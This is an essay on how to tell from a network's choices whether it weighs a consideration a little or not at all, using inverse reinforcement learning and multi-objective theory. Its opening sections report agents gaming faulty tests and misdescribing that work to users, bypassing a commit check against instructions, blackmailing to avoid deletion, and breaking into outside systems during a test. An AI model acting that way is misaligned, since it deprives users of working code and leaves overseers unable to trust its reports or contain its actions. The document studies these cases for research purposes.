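# Whether a trained neural network cares a little about something or not at all

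## What it means to say that a network cares a little

A trained neural network sometimes acts against a consideration that it plainly represents, such as a user's real intent or the harm an action would do to someone. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and gave it a test that wrongly expected 100°C to equal 210°F. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model considered returning a number that would fool the faulty test, "although that feels like cheating". It then submitted code that passed the test, and told the user that the function applied the documented formula while preserving a "calibration expectation" at 100°C.

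Perhaps the model gave the user's intent some weight in that choice but gave passing the tests more. Or perhaps it gave the intent no weight at all, which is indifference, and the remark about cheating had no effect on what it did next. Both explanations fit this episode, but they predict different behavior in other cases. A model that gives intent a small weight should respect it where cheating gains very little or where the user stands to lose a great deal, whereas an indifferent model will respect it only when doing so happens to serve some other end. A company that has seen an agent cheat on a temperature converter needs to know which kind of model it has before deciding whether to let it work on payroll software.

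The episode is typical. Across 20 coding tasks whose tests contradicted their specifications, Ozer and Nti recorded 467 cheating episodes from five models. Two language models judged the episodes and agreed that the agent's reasoning had recognised the contradiction in 454 of them. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among the five models that cheated. In 161 episodes the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Two Claude models faced the same tasks 240 times and never cheated. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) surveys similar findings from other laboratories, including cases in which agents cheated even though their reasoning mentioned an instruction not to.

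### Networks, policies and rewards

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers often call these numbers weights, but "parameters" is the safer name here because "weight" can also mean how much one consideration counts against another. A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. When a program runs the model repeatedly and connects its output to a file system, the program can carry out actions that the text specifies, such as opening a file or running tests. A network's policy is the rule it implements for assigning probabilities to actions in a given situation.

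Training usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast amount of human writing. Writing about software is full of remarks on what users want and what counts as cheating, so a network that predicts such writing has to keep track of both. Pretraining scores the network only on its predictions, whether or not the people in the text act on what they know.

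Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The network attempts a task several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common variant in which the algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same task, and divides by the spread of those rewards, so that attempts scoring above the average become more likely. As Rogero points out, most rewards are proxies, such as passing tests as a stand-in for working code. A trick that makes the tests pass therefore earns the same reward as working code, and training reinforces it in the same way.

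METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an earlier collection of such cases from an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. Reward is given during training, so the model's behaviour in an evaluation is evidence of how training shaped it. "It cheated because it wanted the reward" is one hypothesis about the policy, and it needs support like any other.

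### Caring, with no claim about feeling

An objective is anything on which an option can score higher or lower, such as task success or avoiding harm. In the functional sense, a network cares about an objective if, across a range of situations, changing only how the options score on it changes how likely the network is to choose them. The network cares a little if the effect on its choices is small compared with that of a competing objective, and is indifferent if there is no effect. This definition leaves open whether the network feels anything. Ozer and Nti's term "functional self-control" similarly covers patterns of behaviour and makes no claim about inner experience.

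A post on investigating the causes of bad behaviour in AI models, *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, similarly defines motivations as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts. In one of its cases, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but many old type errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it got around the check, against its instructions. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer. The post calls this laziness, meaning only that the amount of work affects the model's choice. The result also hints that the instruction has some effect, since a policy that responded only to effort would keep using the workaround until fixing the errors became easier.

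The definition requires a range of situations because behavior in a single situation can be misleading evidence of what a network cares about. The same post describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them, which looks like a concern for self-preservation. Much of this apparent motive came from one instruction in the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

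Wording had an even larger effect in the coding tasks. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, and no model cheated in 280 further episodes. The sentence both clarified what the user wanted and removed the penalty for leaving a test to fail, so the result doesn't show whether the agents had cared about the specification all along. Agents that gave a small weight to the user's intent would stop cheating once they had no competing reason to cheat, but so would agents that gave it no weight and simply did whatever the instructions described as acceptable. METR's older results give some reason to suspect that the permission to fail mattered, since asking OpenAI's model o3 not to cheat on one task had almost no effect on how often it planned to. This is only a suspicion, because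 the models and tasks differ.

### Representing a consideration and being moved by it

A network represents a consideration if something in its output or internal activity varies with it reliably enough for an observer to infer the consideration. The network is moved by the consideration only if its action also depends on it.

A network's statements are the easiest of its representations to find, but they can predict its actions poorly. After o3 planned to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and it rejected the shortcut in all of them. When they asked it to imagine human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals. It then cheated in 86% of the coding episodes.

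*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should hold back from acting, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In an awareness failure, the agent does not recognise the constraint; in a compliance failure, it recognises the constraint and goes ahead. Only a compliance failure raises the question of whether the constraint was outweighed or the agent was indifferent to it, so an investigator has to rule out an awareness failure first. This can be hard, because an agent can notice a contradiction and still be wrong about which side the user wants it to follow. The agents in the coding study nearly always noticed that test and specification disagreed, yet one of them reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" because it had no permission to change them.

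Representations inside the network raise the same problem. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post, describes a network of about 600,000 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the digits of the answer from its internal activity without error. The author then copied pieces of that activity from one sum into another to see whether the answer changed to match. Some pieces passed this test, but others that had looked just as convincing on the examples where the author found them failed on new ones. If a network that only adds can contain readable information it doesn't use, then a readable pattern for "the user would object" is by itself weak evidence that a network cares about the objection.

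The opposite error is to conclude that a network gives a consideration no weight because the network acted against it in every observed case. The same post describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Investigators found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but that such concerns only rarely made them stop. Those rare stops could reflect a small weight on the concerns, or they could have had an unrelated cause, and counting them cannot distinguish between the two.

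Talk of weights may also assume that a network is more unified than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* credits the researcher Jack Lindsey with observing that one circuit might drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. Such a network would really represent disapproval, but the disapproval would have no influence on the action, so the network would be indifferent in the functional sense, however sincere the disapproval sounded.

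### Three places where a weight can sit

People who say that an objective "has a small weight" may mean its weight in the reward used in training, in the description that best fits the network's behaviour, or in the mechanism that produces the action.

Developers who want a model to meet several objectives commonly multiply each objective's score by a weight and add up the results (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). With a competing objective R1, such as passing tests, and a possibly weak objective R2, such as respecting the user's intent, the sum is R1 + w·R2. The reward weight w is a number in the training script, and it only loosely determines how the finished policy behaves. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. The weight can also have no effect, however large it is,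 when training compares attempts within a group. If every attempt has the same score on R2, subtracting the group average cancels that score and removes w from the update. Wang and colleagues change the weights during training, shrinking each one as its objective approaches its maximum score.

An observer can instead ignore the script, score the options on R1 and R2, and find the w that lets R1 + w·R2 best predict the network's choices. This is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to values that would explain it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to gpt-oss-20b as it moves around a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The paper assumes that the probability of a move grows exponentially with the value of the state it leads to, and fits those values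 to the model's moves. With four moves to choose from, values built from the model's internal activity before it reasoned predicted 29.2% of moves in held-out data, and values built from its activity after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Fitting produces numbers even when the network computes nothing like a sum, and this level of accuracy suggests that the fitted values describe the model's choices only loosely.

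The causal weight is a property of the mechanism that produces the action. Some internal variable may stand for R2, so that changing it by one unit shifts the probability of the honest action by a definite amount. In older chess programs, for example, a programmer wrote a line of code that adds up material and position, each multiplied by a number. Nobody writes such a line into a trained network, and there may be no single variable to find. Researchers search for one by editing internal activity while the network runs. Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model's action by transplanting reasoning text from another decision. Their edits to internal activity gave only limited control, even though classifiers could detect the relevant information there. Other edits might have worked better.

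An invented example shows how much the three numbers can differ. Developers train a coding agent on R1 + 0.5·R2, so the reward weight is 0.5. R1 counts the tests that pass, and R2 is 1 if the agent leaves the user's test file alone and 0 otherwise. During training the developers compute R1 from a hidden copy of the tests, so editing the test file never raises R1 and always lowers the reward by 0.5. The policy learns to avoid these edits. Every test file in training also begins with the words "do not edit".

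After release, an observer studies the agent in projects where the files carry the same words, "do not edit", but no hidden copy exists, so an edit would turn failures into passes. The sum R1 + 2·R2 best predicts the agent's choices, so the fitted weight is 2. A researcher then finds the internal pattern that represents "this edit tampers with the user's tests" and deletes it while the agent runs. The agent's choices don't change. When the researcher deletes the pattern that responds to the words "do not edit", the agent starts editing. The causal weight of the tampering variable is therefore zero, and the fitted weight would also drop to zero in a project whose files lack those words.

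The developer, the observer and the researcher can each report a correct number and still disagree about whether the agent cares about tampering. Under the functional definition, the reward weight in the training script counts for less, because it is evidence about how the policy came to be and isn't direct evidence about what the policy now responds to. Choosing between the fitted weight and the causal weight is harder, and theories of desire differ on which to use.

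### The order of work

An investigator therefore has to state the two hypotheses exactly, including which weight they concern, and then decide what observations would count for each before running tests. Otherwise, either hypothesis can be made to fit the behaviour after it has been observed. According to the arithmetic post, if the agents in the Hugging Face incident had stopped, people could have written just as plausibly that the agents understood the boundary and decided to respect it.

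*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post on warning shots, follows a compatible routine. It draws hypotheses from the model's written reasoning, then changes the environment to test their predictions. It looks for agreement between separate experiments because there is no independent record of why a model acted. It also shows how hard a negative result can be to interpret, which is why advance decisions are so important here. To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was going against the user's wishes, the experimenters let it choose a narrow review that would miss its workaround. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. That could mean it held no such belief, or that it recognised the test, misunderstood the options or had some competing reason not to hide anything. Indifference is also a claim that something is absent, so a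 failed search supports it only to the extent that the search could have detected a small weight.

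## Writing the two hypotheses as weights

To state the two hypotheses exactly, an investigator can score each option on the competing objective R1 and the possibly weak objective R2, and suppose that the policy picks the option with the highest R1 + w·R2, where w is the fitted weight. If w is above zero but too small to change the choice at hand, R1 outweighed R2, and if w is zero, the policy is indifferent to R2.

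R1 can be given a multiplier of 1 without loss of generality, because the choices that maximise a weighted sum of two objectives depend only on the ratio of their weights, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves. For example, a policy that maximises 3·R1 + 0.03·R2 makes the same choices as one that maximises R1 + 0.01·R2. The model also leaves out randomness to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A language model usually behaves more like a softmax policy, which picks higher-scoring options more often but doesn't always pick the best one.

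Suppose a coding agent chooses the option with the higher total score, where w is the weight on respecting the user's intent. Option A, a cheat, scores 10 on task success and 0 on respecting intent, so its total is 10. Option B, an honest attempt, scores 9 and 4, so its total is 9 + 4w. The agent therefore cheats whenever w is below 0.25. B's total is 9 if w = 0, 9.04 if w = 0.01 and 9.8 if w = 0.2, and the agent cheats in all three cases. Even if an investigator watched it make this choice a thousand times, they couldn't tell which of the three weights it has.

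We can replace B with option C, which scores (9.9, 40). C gives up only a tenth of a point of task success and does far more for the user. Its total is 9.9 + 40w, which beats A's when w exceeds 0.0025. An agent with w = 0.01 gives C a total of 10.3 and chooses it, while an indifferent agent still cheats. The two hypotheses now predict different actions, although an agent with w = 0.001 would still look indifferent.

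### What a refusal proves and what a sacrifice proves

The same reasoning works for any pair of options. Suppose the first option is better on R1 by an amount L, and the second is better on R2 by an amount G. Choosing the second option loses L and gains w·G, so the policy chooses it when w is greater than L/G, the switching threshold. If the policy chooses the first option, then w is at most L/G, and if it chooses the second, w is at least L/G.

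Several choices together narrow the range. If an agent refuses B, its weight is at most 0.25, and if it accepts C, its weight is at least 0.0025. If it then refuses an option scoring (9.5, 10), the upper bound drops to 0.05. Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour often use such inequalities. In the version that *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, every action the agent passed over adds a linear constraint on the weights, with some slack for choices that violate it slightly.

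Both L and G are positive, so every threshold is positive too, and a single sacrifice refutes indifference by putting w above a positive number. A refusal only lowers the ceiling on w, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.0025 and then to 0.0001. After any finite number of refusals, the ceiling is still above zero, and every weight beneath it fits the record as well as zero does. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which an experimenter who offers more and more pairwise choices will converge on a subject's true preference. For an indifferent subject, the range would keep narrowing around zero but would still contain some small positive weights at every stage.

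A choice between two options that tie exactly on R1 could rule out any positive weight, but a tester can rarely guarantee that the tie is exact for the agent. If it is exact and the agent takes the option with less R2, the ceiling is 0/G, which is zero. If the tester overlooked a difference of 0.001 in R1 in that option's favor and the gain in R2 was 4, the same choice allows any weight up to 0.00025. An agent with some randomness will also sometimes take the worse of two tied options, whatever its weight.

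Refusing B and C does not rule out a negative weight. An agent with w = −0.1, which prefers to thwart the user, would refuse both, as an indifferent agent would. The tester can exclude such an agent by offering it a chance to harm the user at a small loss to itself, such as (9.9, −40) against (10, 0). Refusing this offer means that w is no lower than −0.0025. If an agent refuses both this offer and C, its weight is between −0.0025 and 0.0025, and the evidence supports "it doesn't care" only in that sense.

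A sacrifice rules out a weight of zero only if the model is right about what the agent gave up. If the agent expected the cheat to fail, A was never worth 10 to it, and it gave up nothing by choosing C. A refusal has a similar weakness, because an agent that didn't notice the 40 points of R2 was in effect choosing between 10 and 9.9. Both bounds assume that the agent's scores are the same as the tester's.

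Some agents' choices can't be described by a weighted sum at all. Suppose the agent may choose among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and it picks (4, 4). That option beats (10, 0) only if w is above 1.5, and it beats (0, 10) only if w is below about 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, even though neither of the other options is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes that weighted sums can't reach every such compromise. An agent that reliably compromises like this may care a good deal about R2 even though no weight fits its choices. A lower bound that exceeds an upper bound is another sign that a single sum doesn't describe the agent.

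### "Low" depends on the units, and zero doesn't

If R2 counts dollars of damage avoided and w is 0.01, then counting in cents makes w 0.0001, but the agent makes the same choices. Calling a weight low therefore means nothing without the units of both objectives. Readers can judge the weight if they are told that the agent will give up one point of task success to save a user $100, but not to save $99.

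Changing the units of a reward can change what a policy learns, even when the weights stay fixed. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions that scored differently on two objectives. With a weight of 0.1 on the first objective and 0.9 on the second, it learned the action that was best for the second. When the researchers multiplied all rewards for the first objective by 20, the policy learned the action that was best for the first, even though the second still had nine times the weight.

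They replaced the weights on rewards with a separate limit on how far each objective could move the policy in a training step, and the resulting policies stayed the same after the rescaling. An objective with a limit of zero still has no influence in this scheme. A weight of zero in the weighted sum also stays zero whatever the units, since zero per dollar is zero per penny. Indifference is therefore a claim about the agent itself, whereas whether a weight counts as low depends partly on the units. However, an agent's choices can never fully establish that it is indifferent.

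### Tie-breaking priority

An agent may use R2 only to choose between options that are equal on R1. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define this lexicographic, or lexical, ordering for any number of objectives. The policy maximises the first objective, then maximises the second among all the policies that do equally well on the first, and so on. They point out that a single reward can't in general encode such an ordering straightforwardly, because the agent will sometimes get more reward by putting the less important objective first.

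The earlier examples show how this rule differs from a small weight. Between (10, 0) and (10, 4), an agent with w = 0.01 and a tie-breaking agent both choose the second option. Between A and C, which gives 0.1 less R1, the agent with the small weight chooses C, but the tie-breaking agent chooses A and would do so even if C offered 40 million points of R2. A tie-breaking agent isn't indifferent in the functional sense, since R2 changes some of its choices. But exact ties are rare when R1 takes many values, so it usually acts as an indifferent agent would.

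A refusal of C can't establish tie-breaking either, because an agent with w = 0.001 also refuses. On any fixed and finite set of options, tie-breaking and a small enough weight produce the same choices. If the smallest nonzero difference in R1 is 0.1 and the largest difference in R2 is 40, every positive weight below 0.0025 acts like a tie-breaker. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) cites a well-known result of this kind for linear programmes, which are optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints. It adds that the weights needed in existing results depend on the particular problem. A tester can therefore break the equivalence by offering a smaller loss in R1 or a larger gain in R2.

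Working algorithms need some tolerance. Skalse and colleagues let their agents treat two actions as tied if their values on the higher-ranked objective differ by less than a small amount. An agent with a tolerance of 0.2 will give up 0.1 of R1 for C, and would do so for almost any gain in R2. An agent with w = 0.01 gives up 0.1 of R1 only if it gains more than 10 in R2. The table shows how each kind of agent responds when the alternative to A has the scores on the left.

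| Alternative to A (10, 0) | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | Exact tie-breaking | Tie-breaking, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | either | takes it | takes it | takes it |
| (9.9, 4) | keeps A | keeps A | keeps A | takes it |
| (9.9, 40) | keeps A | takes it | keeps A | takes it |
| (9, 4) | keeps A | keeps A | keeps A | keeps A |
| (9, 400) | keeps A | takes it | keeps A | keeps A |

A tester who offered only (9.9, 40) would mistake the tolerant tie-breaker for an agent with a small weight. The mistake would matter later, when respecting the user meant giving up a whole point and the agent refused no matter how large the benefit. To tell the two agents apart, the tester has to vary the points given up and the benefit separately.

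### A weight that changes with the situation

The weight may also depend on context. An agent might give the user's intent a weight of 0.01 when the prompt mentions the user and zero when it doesn't, or have one weight in tests and another in real use. Wording can change behavior a lot, as it did for the coding agents that stopped cheating after Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their instructions. A sacrifice made in one context shows that the weight isn't zero there, but it could still be zero in other contexts.

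If w can differ in every situation under this hypothesis, no record of choices can contradict it, because each choice has its own weight. The tester therefore has to say in advance which situations share a weight, and then check whether the bounds on w from those situations are consistent.

Economists have met the same difficulty when comparing people rather than situations. Some travellers seem to ignore the fare when they choose between train journeys. Researchers have often estimated how many by fitting a model with two groups, one that gives the fare some weight and one whose weight is fixed at zero. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) argue that the zero-weight group also includes people who care a little about the fare. They studied 368 British rail and bus commuters, who each chose among three journeys ten times. The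 usual two-group model implied that 44% of them ignored the fare.

The researchers then estimated the weight in both groups from the data. This model fitted much better. The second group, with 52% of the commuters, had a weight on fare about a fourteenth as large as the first group's but clearly different from zero. A third model kept the second group's weight at zero and let the weights of everyone else vary continuously. In that model, the share of people ignoring the fare fell to zero. The share ignoring two minor factors stayed high, at 48% for the average length of delays and 60% for a free text-message service about delays.

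These results are a reason to distrust zeros from a model that allows only zero or one typical weight, but they don't prove that every commuter cared about the fare. The continuous distribution that Hess and colleagues used includes weights arbitrarily close to zero, so it can count a commuter who truly ignored the fare as one who cared slightly. They acknowledge that this error is also possible. In a second study, of 996 rail commuters, the same kind of model still put 16% at zero for fare, a figure they found hard to believe.

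### A weight on a stand-in

The weight that seems to be on R2 may instead be on something that usually accompanies it. Let R3 be how honest the work looks to the user, and suppose that in every test the honest option also looks more honest, by the same number of points. The full sum is R1 + w2·R2 + w3·R3, but the two weights affect the agent's choices only through their total, w2 + w3. If that total is 0.01, all of it may be on honesty or all of it on appearances, or the agent may have a weight of 0.5 on appearances and −0.49 on honesty.

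A sacrifice in these tests shows that at least one of the weights is not zero, but either one could still be zero, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The tester needs a case in which only one of the weights could lead to a sacrifice, such as a shortcut that no user could ever detect. Anyone who never removed the words "do not edit" would have misjudged the agent that protected test files only when they carried those words.

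### What inverse reinforcement learning has proved

So far the tester has known R1 and R2 and has only had to find w. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often know less and try to recover the whole reward, meaning a number for every action in every situation. They have proved how much of it is identifiable, meaning how much they could determine from unlimited observation.

If an agent always takes a best action, its behaviour reveals very little about its reward. A constant reward makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact extent of the ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even a complete list of the best actions in every situation fixes the reward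 only up to changes that leave those actions best. Choices without randomness reveal only the order of the options. If the choices are somewhat random and the randomness has a known form, they reveal more, because the frequency of a choice then depends on how much better one option is than another.

Yet randomness doesn't remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who knows a softmax-type policy perfectly can still assign any long-run value v(s) to each situation s and find a reward to match:

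f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, π(a|s) is the probability of that action, and λ sets how random the policy is. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next situation. Counting the unknowns explains the result. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so ten remain free, one for each situation.

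The free part takes the form researchers call potential shaping, in which the agent receives a bonus on entering a situation and loses the same amount on leaving it. Some objectives consist entirely of potential shaping. Suppose R2 gives a point whenever the agent locks a user's file and takes a point away whenever it unlocks one. In tasks that begin and end with the file unlocked, every course of action scores a total of zero on R2. Discounting aside, an agent with a weight of 100 on R2 acts just like an indifferent one in these tasks, and the tester will see a difference only in tasks that can end with the file locked.

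*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit comes from the model, not from any particular method of estimation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous situations and actions, and adds that the reward can also take any value in situations that never occur under the policy. So if no user could come to harm in the observed runs, those runs place no limit on the weight the agent gives to harm.

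The weighted sum R1 + w·R2 leaves only one number unknown, while a general reward leaves one for every situation, but it does so by assuming that the reward is made up of these two scores. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that restricting the reward to a sum of a few known quantities makes identification easier, provided that none of the quantities is a combination of the others. A tester who uses the weighted sum relies on the same restriction, and an error in either score will cause an error in w.

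### How rational is the agent?

All these theorems assume a known link between what the agent values and what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

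The agent that prefers A to C may be a competent maximiser with w = 0. It may instead have w = 1 and a planner that fails to account for the user whenever tests are running. It may even value the opposite of R1 and have a planner that always picks the option it values least. Observing the agent in more environments can't distinguish these possibilities, because all three pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy in every environment.

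Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program, the absurd pairs are among the simplest, and a sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same length with the reward reversed. They don't fully prove this, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages. They conclude that an observer needs some assumption about the reward or the planner that can't come from observation.

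The theorem is only a limited problem for caring in the functional sense, because an agent whose planner never lets R2 affect a choice counts as indifferent whatever its reward. It is a bigger problem for predicting how an agent will behave after a change. With more time to think, or a reminder, the agent with the forgetful planner may start to choose C, while the agent with w = 0 will not. Systematic mistakes can also look like low weights. An agent that values intent highly but forgets it nine times in ten will respect it in about a tenth of cases, and a tester who assumes the agent is competent apart from some random error may report that it cares a little.

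### What several environments add

When the planner is known, a change of environment can remove much of the ambiguity. The bonuses in potential shaping cancel only for a particular discount factor and particular transition probabilities, which are the odds of moving from one situation to the next. A reward that fits by accident in one environment will therefore usually fail in another. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues gave a test for whether the environments differ enough. With n situations, the observer builds a matrix from the discount factors and transition probabilities of both environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly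 independent rows.

Rolland and colleagues show that if some variable changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments is enough to identify the agent's full reward. An agent might value sunny days, for instance, but since it can't bring them about, the preference never shows in its choices. This gap is harmless as long as the agent has no influence on the variable.

A subtler and more dangerous gap appears when an action can lead to several outcomes, because behaviour may fix only the average reward across them. Suppose that releasing an update harms the user half the time, and the agent acts as though releasing it were worth −1. The reward could be −2 for harm and 0 for a safe release, or 0 for harm and −2 for a safe release. Both average −1 and produce the same behaviour. If the agent moves to a setting where the update always harms the user, releasing it is worth −2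 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the odds of the outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value in the new one. Their result requires that the reward can vary with the outcome as well as the action, which applies here because a concern about harm is a concern about outcomes. A tester should therefore vary the probability of the harm as well as its size.

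### Several objectives at once

Results from 2025 and 2026 deal with several objectives directly, and they show that what an observer can recover depends heavily on what the observer knows beforehand. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) considers the favourable case, where the observer knows how each option scores on every objective and someone with hidden weights makes noisy comparisons between options. It proves that, under certain conditions, enough comparisons recover the weights to within any chosen error. The main condition is that the options' differences on any one objective must not be a fixed combination of their differences on the others.

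That condition fails when honesty and the appearance of honesty always differ by the same amount. It also fails when every test uses the same exchange rate. If every test trades one point of R1 for four of R2, the tester has examined only one threshold, 0.25, however many tests there were. And since the theorem guarantees a small error but not zero error, it can't establish that a weight is exactly zero.

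An objective may also act as a prohibition, with no exchange rate at all. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer weights and prohibitions together. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, and barred both from water. From 20 unlabelled routes, their method identified water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither kind of traveller had any reason to go there. Similarly, an agent that has never tampered with a user's files may have a firm rule against it or may never have had anything to gain from it.

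The hardest case is when the observer doesn't know how the options score on each objective. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a judge compare two courses of action and give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the answers depend on the sum of the differences across objectives and on how widely those differences are spread. They proved that a rich enough set of comparisons determines the sum, but the comparisons don't determine the separate objectives.

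With two objectives, the observer still can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. Suppose option A beats option B by 6 on the first objective and by 2 on the second. These differences add up to 8, and each is 2 away from their average of 4. A judge who is half as sensitive to conflict and sees differences of 8 and 0 would answer the same way, because the sum is the same and the spread is twice as large. So would a judge who is a third as sensitive and sees differences of 10 and −2. For this pair of options, the same answers therefore fit a second objective that favours A, one that is neutral and one that favours B. With three or more conflicting objectives, a continuous family of possibilities fits the answers even if the observer knows the judge's sensitivity.

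The theorem of Drago and colleagues covers their own model of how a judge answers, and other models might reveal more. A tester who scores the options on the user's intent before looking at the network's choices can use those choices to put bounds on the weight of that intent. If the tester instead tries to infer both the network's objectives and their weights from the same choices, those choices may determine only the total.

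## Deciding what kind of fact would settle it

An agent's choices can narrow the weight it gives something to a small range around zero, but they can't show that the weight is exactly zero. Someone might reply that there is no further fact about where in that range the weight falls. If two coding agents have cheated on the same tasks and been honest on the same tasks, saying that one cares a little and the other is indifferent may only be a claim about situations that have never arisen. Whether that reply is right depends on how alike the two agents are and on what it takes to have a desire.

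### Three grades of sameness

Two networks have the same record if they have acted alike on every observed input. They have the same policy if they would act alike, with the same probabilities, on every possible input. They have the same workings if they also respond alike to internal changes and to further training.

Three toy networks illustrate the grades. Each network reads a description of two options, computes a total for each option, and picks the one with the higher total, or the one listed first if the totals are equal. The blind network computes only R1. The disconnected network computes R1 and R2, multiplies R2 by zero, and adds the result to R1. The weighted network does the same but multiplies R2 by 0.01.

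Suppose every choice so far has been between (10, 0) and (9, 4), with R1 written first. All three networks pick (10, 0) every time. In a choice between (10, 0) and (9.9, 40), only the weighted network would pick the second option. The blind and disconnected networks make the same choice on every input, since adding zero never changes a total, so they differ only in their internal workings. An engineer could turn the disconnected network into the weighted one by raising its multiplier to 0.01, but the blind network has no such multiplier.

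| Pair | Same record? | Same policy? | Same workings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and disconnected | yes | yes | no |
| Blind and weighted | yes, so far | no | no |
| Disconnected and weighted | yes, so far | no | no |

Further training would also distinguish the blind network from the disconnected one. Suppose they choose with some randomness, and a training algorithm rewards them for choosing (9.9, 40). The algorithm adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would raise the reward. In the disconnected network, raising the multiplier by 0.001 adds 0.04 to that option's total and nothing to the other's, so the multiplier starts to rise at once. The blind network first has to learn to calculate R2 or a substitute for it.

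A nonzero weight on R2 doesn't always change the policy. Suppose the inputs can only describe options whose R2 lies between 0 and 5, and whose R1 always differs by at least 0.1. The lowest possible switching threshold is then 0.1/5, or 0.02, so a weight of 0.01 never changes a choice. This "outvoted" network has the same policy as the blind one, even though R2 enters every total it computes. The policies match only because the network always chooses the option with the higher total. If one option had 0.1 less R1 and 5 more R2 than the other, a softmax policy with the same weight and a temperature of 1 would choose it 48.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for an indifferent network.

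Real networks can also produce the same output by different means. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network evolved in an open-ended search called Picbreeder, and the other was trained conventionally on that single picture. Their internal activity looked radically different. When the researchers varied connection strengths in networks of both kinds, the evolved ones were far better at varying the concepts underlying a picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) uses symmetry to make the general point that two representations can be equivalent to anyone who only observes outputs and still give different results once someone intervenes.

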